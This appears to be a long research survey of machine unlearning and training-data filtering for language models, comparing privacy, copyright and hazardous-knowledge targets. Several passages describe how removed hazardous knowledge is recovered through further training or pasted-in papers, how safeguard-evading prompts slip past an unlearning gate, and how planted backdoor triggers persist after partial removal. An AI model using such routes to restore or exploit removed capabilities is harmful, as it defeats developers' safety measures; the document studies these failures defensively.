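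Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained on protein sequences. Someone might misuse such models to design a pathogen. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered the models' performance on those proteins but not on others.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it took to bring the 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered level. It took only 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, but 13 times as much after replacing fragments. The advantage of filtering over unlearning therefore depends heavily on how much of the topic gets past the filter.

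Barez and colleagues worried that a model without hazardous knowledge would be worse at refusing hazardous requests. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never received medical fragments refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary ones. It probably learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar, which is enough for refusing hazardous requests. But it couldn't reliably tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily make it refuse one and discuss the other. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

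Filtering toxic language has worked less well, and in some studies it made models easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering is much more effective at stopping a model from helping with a virus because that help requires precise facts, while rudeness does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

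### Parameters that a developer can delete

A developer can train on hazardous text instead of discarding it, and control which parameters it changes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea. For each passage, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to every parameter. Gradient routing blocks parts of that adjustment so that a chosen kind of text changes only a chosen region of the network, which the developer later deletes.

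The method also works on unlabelled text. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues made a model store the word "California" in one of its internal numbers. After training, the same number was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had routed none of those words. They call this effect absorption, meaning that once a region specialises in a topic, related text tends to change that region too.

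Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the hazardous topic and treat each passage according to its label:

| Label | Parameters used to process the passage | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | Reserved part only |
| Harmless | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
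| Uncertain | All | All |

Suppose a hazardous passage would normally raise one parameter in the reserved part by 0.03 and another outside it by 0.02. The program keeps the first change and discards the second. After training, it sets every reserved parameter to zero. The rest of the network can work without the reserved parameters because training on the harmless passages has already adjusted it to do so.

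Shilov and colleagues tested what happens when some hazardous text is left unlabelled. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million fragments, among the unlabelled data. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish fragments, so in effect 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

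Spanish is much easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology. A second experiment came closer to the real problem. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own imperfect topic labels. They then measured how much further training it took to restore the model's predictions of biology text:

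| Method | Steps | Biology text (fragments) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filter out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking lasted as long as the strict filter without discarding three neighbouring subjects, but it needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Part of its durability may come from the masked model being slightly weaker overall. In the later stages, it recovered at the same rate as an equally weak model from the biology-only filter.

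In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several topics at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch any combination on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. This would suit the vetted access that Li and colleagues proposed. A developer can also remove the hazardous knowledge by deleting the modules before publishing the parameters, whereas deleting UUE's modules restores it.

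Roland and colleagues measure forgetting by finding how far through training an ordinary model predicts text on the removed topics equally well. When they labelled only half of the data, GRAM scored 0.60, meaning it predicted this text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering scored 0.85. Much of any text is predictable from general English, so 0.60 is better forgetting than it may sound. In their experiment on children's stories, a model trained with a complete filter still scored 0.65 on one of the topics it had never read about.

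A simpler option for a developer with a poor classifier is to lower its threshold and discard more text. Rathi and Radford found that this can make even a weak classifier an effective filter, given enough training computation. However, it also discards more harmless text, which masking and GRAM avoid.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that has never seen the rules of a board game can often play it if the user pastes them into the prompt. Hazardous knowledge can be reintroduced in the same way, which Shumailov and colleagues called "ununlearning" in 2024. As Shilov and colleagues summarise the argument, removing knowledge leaves a model open to anyone who supplies the dangerous information while using it. The objection applies equally to unlearning, filtering training data and deleting modules, because all three change what the model knows but leave it able to use information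 in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues confirmed with their own models that filtering hazardous material out of training does not stop a model from using such material when it appears in the prompt. They had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text from any source. The two methods therefore complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

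The researchers point out that someone who can find the right abstract can read it without a model. That is a fair reply for these questions, but it is less reassuring for a stronger model that can find twenty papers by itself, compare their methods and explain where an experiment went wrong. A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least control the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only approved users access to a database of sensitive papers.

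The usual unlearning tests can miss leaks from agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed invented personal details in a model's parameters, its prompt or a database it could search. They then checked everything the agent produced along the way, including its reasoning and the results its tools returned. In one case, a method removed a man's date of birth from the final answer, but the database result still showed it. When the details were in the prompt or the database, the agents leaked them on 22–86% of queries. TOFU and MUSE would have missed these leaks because they test only what is in the parameters.

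Some of these leaks are weak evidence about unlearning, because changing the parameters cannot remove a date from a database. The operator should delete the entry instead. Yu and colleagues also count leaks that an ordinary user might never see. But none of the 20 published methods they tested demonstrably removed even the details stored in the parameters.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), concludes that tests on a model alone can't establish that information has been removed from a system with search, memory and tools. An operator can in principle find the other copies of personal data in its own system, but AI developers can't delete the hazardous biology in public journals.

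### What developers say they do

O'Brien and colleagues cite 2025 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that refer to filtering harmful content. None explains precisely what the company removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

OpenAI's model card for its 2025 open-weight model is one of the more specific company disclosures about filtering training data. As quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), it mentions filtering out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily afford such work, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed their secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

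The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes more basic filtering. Beam's developers removed duplicates to reduce memorisation, and also removed sexual content and sensitive personal data. They plan to add filters for individual harms. For the rest of their safety work, they trained the model to follow a set of principles and did not use unlearning.

Confining a topic to deletable parameters would be harder for a company than filtering, because it requires changing the training program. Roland and colleagues expect that building GRAM into a commercial model would take significant effort, and that developers may prefer to avoid the complexity. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

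## Where privacy, copyright and safety differ as targets

Researchers often test one unlearning method on TOFU's invented authors, MUSE's novels and news articles, and WMDP's hazardous questions, then report the scores side by side. That makes them look like three versions of one task, but the targets differ in almost every respect that matters to a developer:

| | Personal records | Copied text and songs | Characters and styles | Hazardous knowledge |
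|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must go? | Facts about one person | Protected wording or melody | Pictures that copy a character (the law rarely protects a style) | The ability to help with a weapon or an attack |
| Can anyone list the training examples? | Mostly, though other websites may repeat the facts | Mostly, though other editions, quotations and cover versions may exist | No, because they include strangers' photographs and toys | No, any forget set is only a sample |
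| Does a retraining reference make sense? | Yes | Yes, but lawful copies may remain in the retain set | Only after someone decides which pictures count | Only after someone decides where the hazardous part of a subject ends |
| Who might try to recover it? | Usually nobody, sometimes an auditor or someone with a grudge | Users who want a free copy, and owners collecting evidence | Users who want the picture | Attackers, who can retrain an open-weight model |
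| What counts as success? | The model behaves as if it had never had the record | No long passage or recognisable tune comes out | No recognisable character comes out, and similar characters survive | An attacker gets little help, even after further training |

Copyright takes up two columns because a recited page of a novel is closer to an insurance number than to a cartoon character.

Specialists sometimes classify the same experiment differently. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit covering all three benchmarks, distinguishes fine-grained tasks, which target particular training examples, from open-ended ones, which target a broad concept or behaviour. It classes MUSE's Harry Potter task as fine-grained and Eldan and Russinovich's as open-ended, although both concern the same novels. Triantafillou and colleagues, however, list Eldan and Russinovich's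 experiment as record deletion. A statement that a model has "unlearned Harry Potter" could therefore refer to either kind of task.

### One example's effect on another

Triantafillou and colleagues base their distinction between record deletion and concept removal on an older one between training and learning. Training lowers a model's error on a fixed set of examples, while learning means doing well on examples the model has never seen. Record deletion undoes the training on a listed set, and concept removal undoes the learning that came from that set.

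How far these come apart depends on how much each example affects the model's other answers. The memorisation score measures the effect of a training example on the model's answer to that same example. Cross-influence, which Kulynych and colleagues defined in 2025, measures the effect of example $i$ on a different example $j$:

$$\mathrm{xinf}(i,j) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

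If a model answers a question about a virus correctly 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time after retraining without a certain paper, the paper's cross-influence on that question is 0.3. Perfect record deletion can therefore have three quite different results:

| Memorisation of the forget set | Effect on other examples | What perfect deletion changes | For example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Nothing | One of thousands of pages explaining how vaccines work |
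| High | Low | Only the answers on the forget set | A private phone number |
| High | High | Those answers and others | The only paper describing a laboratory technique |

Suppose 5,000 documents in the training data explain a hazardous technique, and the developer's forget set contains 50 of them. A model retrained without those 50 might still answer 80% of questions on the technique correctly, the same as the original model, because the other 4,950 documents teach the same thing. If the task is record deletion, the developer can return the model unchanged. If the task is concept removal, the reference is a model trained without any of the 5,000 documents, which might score 25%. The method would then have to lower the score from 80% to 25% using 1% of the relevant documents. The forget set is the same for both tasks and doesn't indicate which one the developer wants, so no algorithm can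 give the right result for both.

The same reasoning applies to a novel that appears 40 times in a model's training data. No single copy has a high memorisation score, because the model could still reproduce the book if it were trained on only the other 39.

Some published results are hard to judge for this reason. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that when gradient ascent or NPO makes a particular answer unlikely, much of the probability moves to paraphrases of it. A model that has unlearned "Her diagnosis is multiple sclerosis" might then say "She has MS". The patient would call that a failure, and so would anyone trying to remove instructions for a weapon. A newspaper publisher would have much less to object to, since anyone may restate the facts of a report in new words. Triantafillou and colleagues question whether the result is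 a defect in NPO, because nobody had settled which of the two tasks NPO was meant for.

Their definition of concept removal requires a set of training examples that carry the concept, and they acknowledge that some abilities have no such set. An image model, for example, learns to detect edges from practically every picture. Finding weaknesses in software is probably similar, because much of it relies on ordinary programming. The retraining reference may therefore not exist, even in principle, for some of the abilities that WMDP's cybersecurity questions are a proxy for.

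### When the forget set is incomplete

The best evidence that methods for one task fail at the other comes from sabotaged training data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) considered a developer who knows that someone has manipulated some of the training pictures but has identified only a fraction of them. They tested two kinds of manipulation on image classifiers. In one, they turned a few pixels white in the bottom-right corner of some pictures and gave them all the same wrong label, so the trained model put any picture with the white patch into that category. In the other, they swapped the labels on half the pictures in two similar categories, such as cats and dogs.

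They then put between 10% and 100% of the manipulated pictures in the forget set. Even at 80%, retraining from scratch on the remaining data didn't remove the damage, and most unlearning methods did no better, since they try to imitate retraining.

CIFAR-10, one of the datasets Goel and colleagues used, has 50,000 training pictures, so manipulating 1% of them changes 500. If the developer finds 400 of those, the other 100 stay in the retain set and make up 0.2% of the data. Goel and colleagues saw similar results when they manipulated only 0.2% of the data to begin with, so the remaining 100 pictures are probably enough to cause the same fault again.

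Retraining is therefore the wrong standard when the forget set is incomplete. Goel and colleagues describe privacy deletion as a computational problem, because the right result is known and the only obstacle is the compute that retraining requires. An incomplete forget set adds a statistical problem, since the developer has to infer what the missing examples are like from the ones found.

Selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parameters that matter most to the forget set, removed the effect of the white patch when given only 10% of the manipulated pictures. But it considerably lowered the model's overall accuracy and failed completely on the swapped labels.

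*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) offers a partial explanation: the result depends on how much the bad examples resemble each other, as well as on how many the developer has found. The model learns the same thing from every picture with a white patch, so a few left in the data can restore the fault during retraining. Random labelling errors have nothing in common, so a missed error affects little besides itself. A strong shared pattern therefore makes retraining less effective but helps a method designed to generalise from a sample. By this reasoning, a song or a cartoon character should be easier to remove using a sample than a broad subject like computer security, though none of these studies tested that.

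*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also reports that existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the developer has found less than 80% of the bad data. Yoon, Jun and No cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often left the planted behaviour in place, even though the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples.

RMU may still generalise from its sample of biology papers despite these results. The failures were worst for methods that retrain on the remaining data, because they feed the undiscovered examples back into the model. RMU's retain set is Wikipedia text, which contains few hazardous papers. In the gradient-masking experiment, researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled and very little leaked, which is more direct evidence that an incomplete list can be enough. But the developer has to adopt gradient masking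 before training.

How much of the data to be unlearned a developer must identify also depends on the purpose. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A developer who removes mislabelled medical images to meet that requirement may not have to find all of them, and doesn't need a privacy guarantee for the ones removed. Someone who asks a company to delete their records would expect it to delete all of them.

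### Which task gets the name

Triantafillou and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for concept removal and call record deletion "untraining". Yoon, Jun and No would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for record deletion and use words such as suppression, editing or alignment for everything else. They would measure the success of record deletion against a model retrained without those records. Marino and colleagues accept both tasks as unlearning if the method changes the model's parameters, and exclude output filters.

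Yoon, Jun and No argue mainly that a list of data defines what to remove in record deletion, while someone has to choose what to remove in concept removal. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must also decide whether it should stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The training data can't settle these questions. The answers depend on what the developer wants the product to do, which Yoon, Jun and No call a policy.

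They also think the loose use of the word leads researchers to run the wrong tests, using the example of unauthorised reasoning traces. Suppose a developer trains a model on step-by-step solutions to maths problems, written by another company's model whose terms forbid this, and later has to unlearn them. Say the model solves 70% of new maths problems, and would solve 55% if retrained without the traces. A method that makes the model refuse every problem in the forget set would pass the usual test, but the model would still solve 70% of new problems because it would keep the general skill it gained from the traces.

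By Yoon, Jun and No's standard, the score on new problems has to fall to 55% and no further. They admit that this is uncomfortable. Most benchmarks would count the drop as lost utility and rate the method lower. This conflict rarely arose in privacy research, because deleting one person's records seldom removes a noticeable skill from a model. To test for such skills, they recommend using problems from outside the forget set and comparing the results with those of the reference. A developer who can't afford to retrain could use the last copy of the model saved before the disputed data went in as the reference.

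The reasoning traces strongly support better tests, but they give weaker support for the proposed limit on what counts as "unlearning". Applying a policy to a training set produces a list of data. O'Brien and colleagues did this when they filtered hazardous biology out of their training data, which gave them a usable retraining reference. Other researchers would have chosen different data to filter, but people can also disagree about what a deletion request covers, such as whether a family photograph counts as one person's data.

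Others would keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add a qualifier, such as "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and a baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because such terms could describe either what the developer put into the algorithm or what came out. Giving an algorithm three photographs might change nothing, remove the influence of those three, or remove the whole concept they show. But "unlearning" is already in general use for both tasks, so a qualifier with a stated reference model is probably the most anyone can hope for.

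### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues worry less about the name than about what judges and policymakers expect unlearning to do. They describe five mismatches between those expectations and the methods:

1. Suppressing an output doesn't remove the data behind it. If a law requires a company to remove a record from its training data, a filter probably won't be enough.
2. Removing data doesn't suppress the output. The CommonCanvas model drew Mickey Mouse without the studio's pictures.
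3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs, which also depend on the prompt. Someone could enter a person's age and address, and the model might correctly guess that person's illness from what it learned about similar people.
4. An output is not the same thing as its use. A harmless chemical fact might be the one step that a user was missing.
5. Unlearning changes things that nobody meant to change.

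Their other example of the second mismatch is a deleted phone number that the model still produces because it has learned the format from other phone numbers. This example is much weaker than Mickey, since a model that guesses ten digits will almost never produce a particular number.

How someone uses a model's output matters more in some settings than in others. It hardly matters for a medical record, because revealing the record is already the harm. It matters a great deal in copyright, where the same picture of Spider-Man may be a lawful parody or an infringement depending on its use, and no change to the model's parameters can prevent one without the other. It matters most for hazardous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues mention that a high-school chemistry course contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model without that knowledge.

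The guess about someone's illness may not mean that unlearning has failed. If the model inferred it from the data of people who agreed to that use, the person who withdrew their own data may have got everything they asked for. However, Bogen and colleagues note that California's privacy regulator treats inferred facts as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile.

One reply to the first mismatch is that people often want only suppression. Bogen and colleagues largely agree, and suggest that researchers who hope to influence policy should pay more attention to it. Suppression has sometimes been enough legally, too. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to stop showing certain links to people searching from EU countries but didn't necessarily have to delete the information it had stored.

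Yoon, Jun and No accept this where the only goal is to control what users see. It isn't enough if others can retrain the model, and it doesn't help someone who objects to a company using their data at all. Bogen and colleagues add that illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, may have to be removed from the training data whatever the model outputs.

They expect courts to ask whether a developer made a reasonable effort, not whether the result was perfect. That seems a fair standard for a deletion request or a model that reproduces song lyrics. It is less reassuring for an open-weight model that can explain how to make a pathogen, because an attacker gets the same help however hard the developer tried to prevent it.

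### One method, several targets

Few experiments have tested the same unlearning method on several targets under comparable conditions. In those that have, the part of the method that protects the model's other abilities carried over to new targets more easily than the part that specifies what to forget.

Until recently, such comparisons were difficult to set up. When Dorna and colleagues began their toolkit, NPO had one formula for TOFU and another for MUSE, and RMU existed only for WMDP. They combined nine methods and 16 measures of forgetting in one program, so a researcher could, for instance, run MUSE's leakage test on TOFU. Yu and colleagues put the number of methods at 13 by September 2026. SimNPO came first in a ranking of eight methods on ten measures, though Dorna and colleagues warn that the ranking procedure has limitations.

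A shared program doesn't make the scores comparable. Dorna and colleagues tested the measures on 30 models that had learned a set of TOFU facts and 30 that hadn't. Word overlap with the correct answer gave an AUC of 0.79, meaning a model with the knowledge outscored one without it in only 79% of pairs. They ran this test only on TOFU, so the measures may do better or worse on other benchmarks. *Leak@k* (2025) avoids word overlap for WMDP because the answers are open-ended and depend on reasoning.

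*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that the models also acquired the knowledge in different ways, through fine-tuning for TOFU and MUSE and through general training for WMDP. Fine-tuned facts can be easier to remove, so a method may do well on TOFU and badly on WMDP because of fine-tuning rather than a difference between privacy and safety.

The experiments in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* avoid this problem by using the same models, without fine-tuning them on the target first, for hazardous biology, cybersecurity and Harry Potter. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini only the name of a subject. It divided the subject into ten parts, listed 20 points about each part for each of four levels of reader, from primary school to PhD, and wrote five short textbook chapters on every point. The 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters became the forget set. The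 retain set was Wikipedia text throughout. For Llama 3 8B and RMU, the results were:

| Target and forget set | Multiple-choice score on the target | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, research papers | 71.0% → 27.8% | 75.3% → 66.4% |
| Biology, generated textbook | 71.0% → 49.2% | 75.3% → 75.6% |
| Harry Potter, excerpts from the novels | 75.6% → 36.8% | 75.3% → 20.6% |
| Harry Potter, generated textbook | 75.6% → 26.2% | 75.3% → 73.3% |

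For biology, the original documents removed far more of the knowledge than the textbook did. For Harry Potter, the textbook removed more, and the excerpts ruined the model's arithmetic. Circuit breaking showed the same reversal with smaller margins. Some of the published figures for the other model, Mistral 7B, contradict each other, so they add little evidence.

A likely reason is that the WMDP questions came from those research papers, which are dense with the relevant terms, while a page of a novel is mostly ordinary English. Scrambling the model's activations on ordinary English would damage its other abilities. The same method and retain set worked for both biology and fiction, but the best kind of forget set was different.

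The textbook approach would not work for private records, because GPT-4o-mini can't write a chapter about a stranger's postcode as it can about Quidditch, which thousands of web pages describe. The approach would also fail to stop a model from reciting a novel if the chapters contained none of the novel's sentences.

Gated activation redirection carried over most completely, and it is the method that leaves every parameter unchanged. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, the developer sorts the forget set into groups of similar texts and stores the model's average activations for each group. When a user's question resembles one of the groups, according to a small separate model that acts as a gate, the program turns the activations away from that average:

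$$h' = (h - \alpha \hat{v}) \cdot \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha \hat{v} \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $\hat{v}$ is the stored direction after subtracting what it shares with the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets how much of $\hat{v}$ to subtract. For an example with two activations instead of thousands, let $h = (3, 4)$, $\hat{v} = (5, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. The subtraction gives $(2, 4)$, and the fraction stretches this back to the original length of 5, giving about $(2.24, 4.47)$. Because the activations keep their original length, later layers can process them normally, unlike the activations RMU produces.

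The same design did well on all three benchmarks. On TOFU, a small Llama model's forget quality was 0.77 after unlearning two authors, but only 0.0014 after unlearning ten. On MUSE's news articles, the design scored 19.9 for exact copying and 55.3 for utility, close to the retraining reference's 20.8 and 55.0. On WMDP, it lowered the cybersecurity score almost to chance with little loss of general knowledge.

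The value of those scores depends on the target. The redirected model scored 0.7 on MUSE's knowledge test, while the reference scored 33.1. The redirected model had lost the facts in the news articles as well as the wording. A patient might welcome a model losing facts about them, but copyright gives a newspaper no right to demand that a model lose the facts it reported.

The method has two further drawbacks for personal data. The operator has to keep and protect a store of directions computed from the records that people wanted deleted. The redirection also overshoots. After unlearning, the forgotten TOFU examples looked less familiar than unseen ones. Given one of each, an attacker who knew this could still pick the forgotten example about 75% of the time, compared with almost always before unlearning.

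For hazardous knowledge, the gate is the weak point. It recognised 86% of the questions about forgotten TOFU authors, but only 74% once the researchers wrapped them in prompts designed to get round safeguards. Any question it misses goes to the original model, which may be tolerable when the question is about someone's biography but not when it is about a weapon. The researchers recommend the method only for models on a company's own servers, because anyone with the parameters could run the model without the gate. The method carried over easily between settings partly because it doesn't try to remove knowledge from the model, which is the hardest requirement in two of the three.

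Even two safety targets sometimes need different forget losses. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) built a variant of RMU for hazardous knowledge, then tried the same loss on toxic language, where it reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to recognise toxic text and found that the direction separating toxic from harmless text differed greatly between layers. A loss that acts on one layer therefore misses most of what separates the two.

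They replaced it with a loss that covers nine layers spread through the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i \in I} \left(M^i(x) \cdot d^i\right)^2\right]$$

where $M^i(x)$ is the activation at layer $i$ for the last fragment of a toxic text $x$, and $d^i$ is the toxic direction at that layer. The loss reaches zero when the activations have no component left in any of those directions. This version reduced toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

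Changing the loss to suit the target doesn't guarantee a good result. On Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's own method for hazardous knowledge scored zero on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, while the untouched model scored 0.29. Given how the paper defines that measure, the model's general knowledge had almost certainly fallen to the level of guessing.

Atil and colleagues used the same retain loss for both targets, which holds the activations on Wikipedia text close to their original direction. They also used the same procedure for adjusting the weight of that loss automatically during training. For toxicity, the procedure ended with a weight of 78 for Mistral and 0.41 for Olmo, so a weight copied from one model to the other would have been off by a factor of almost 200.
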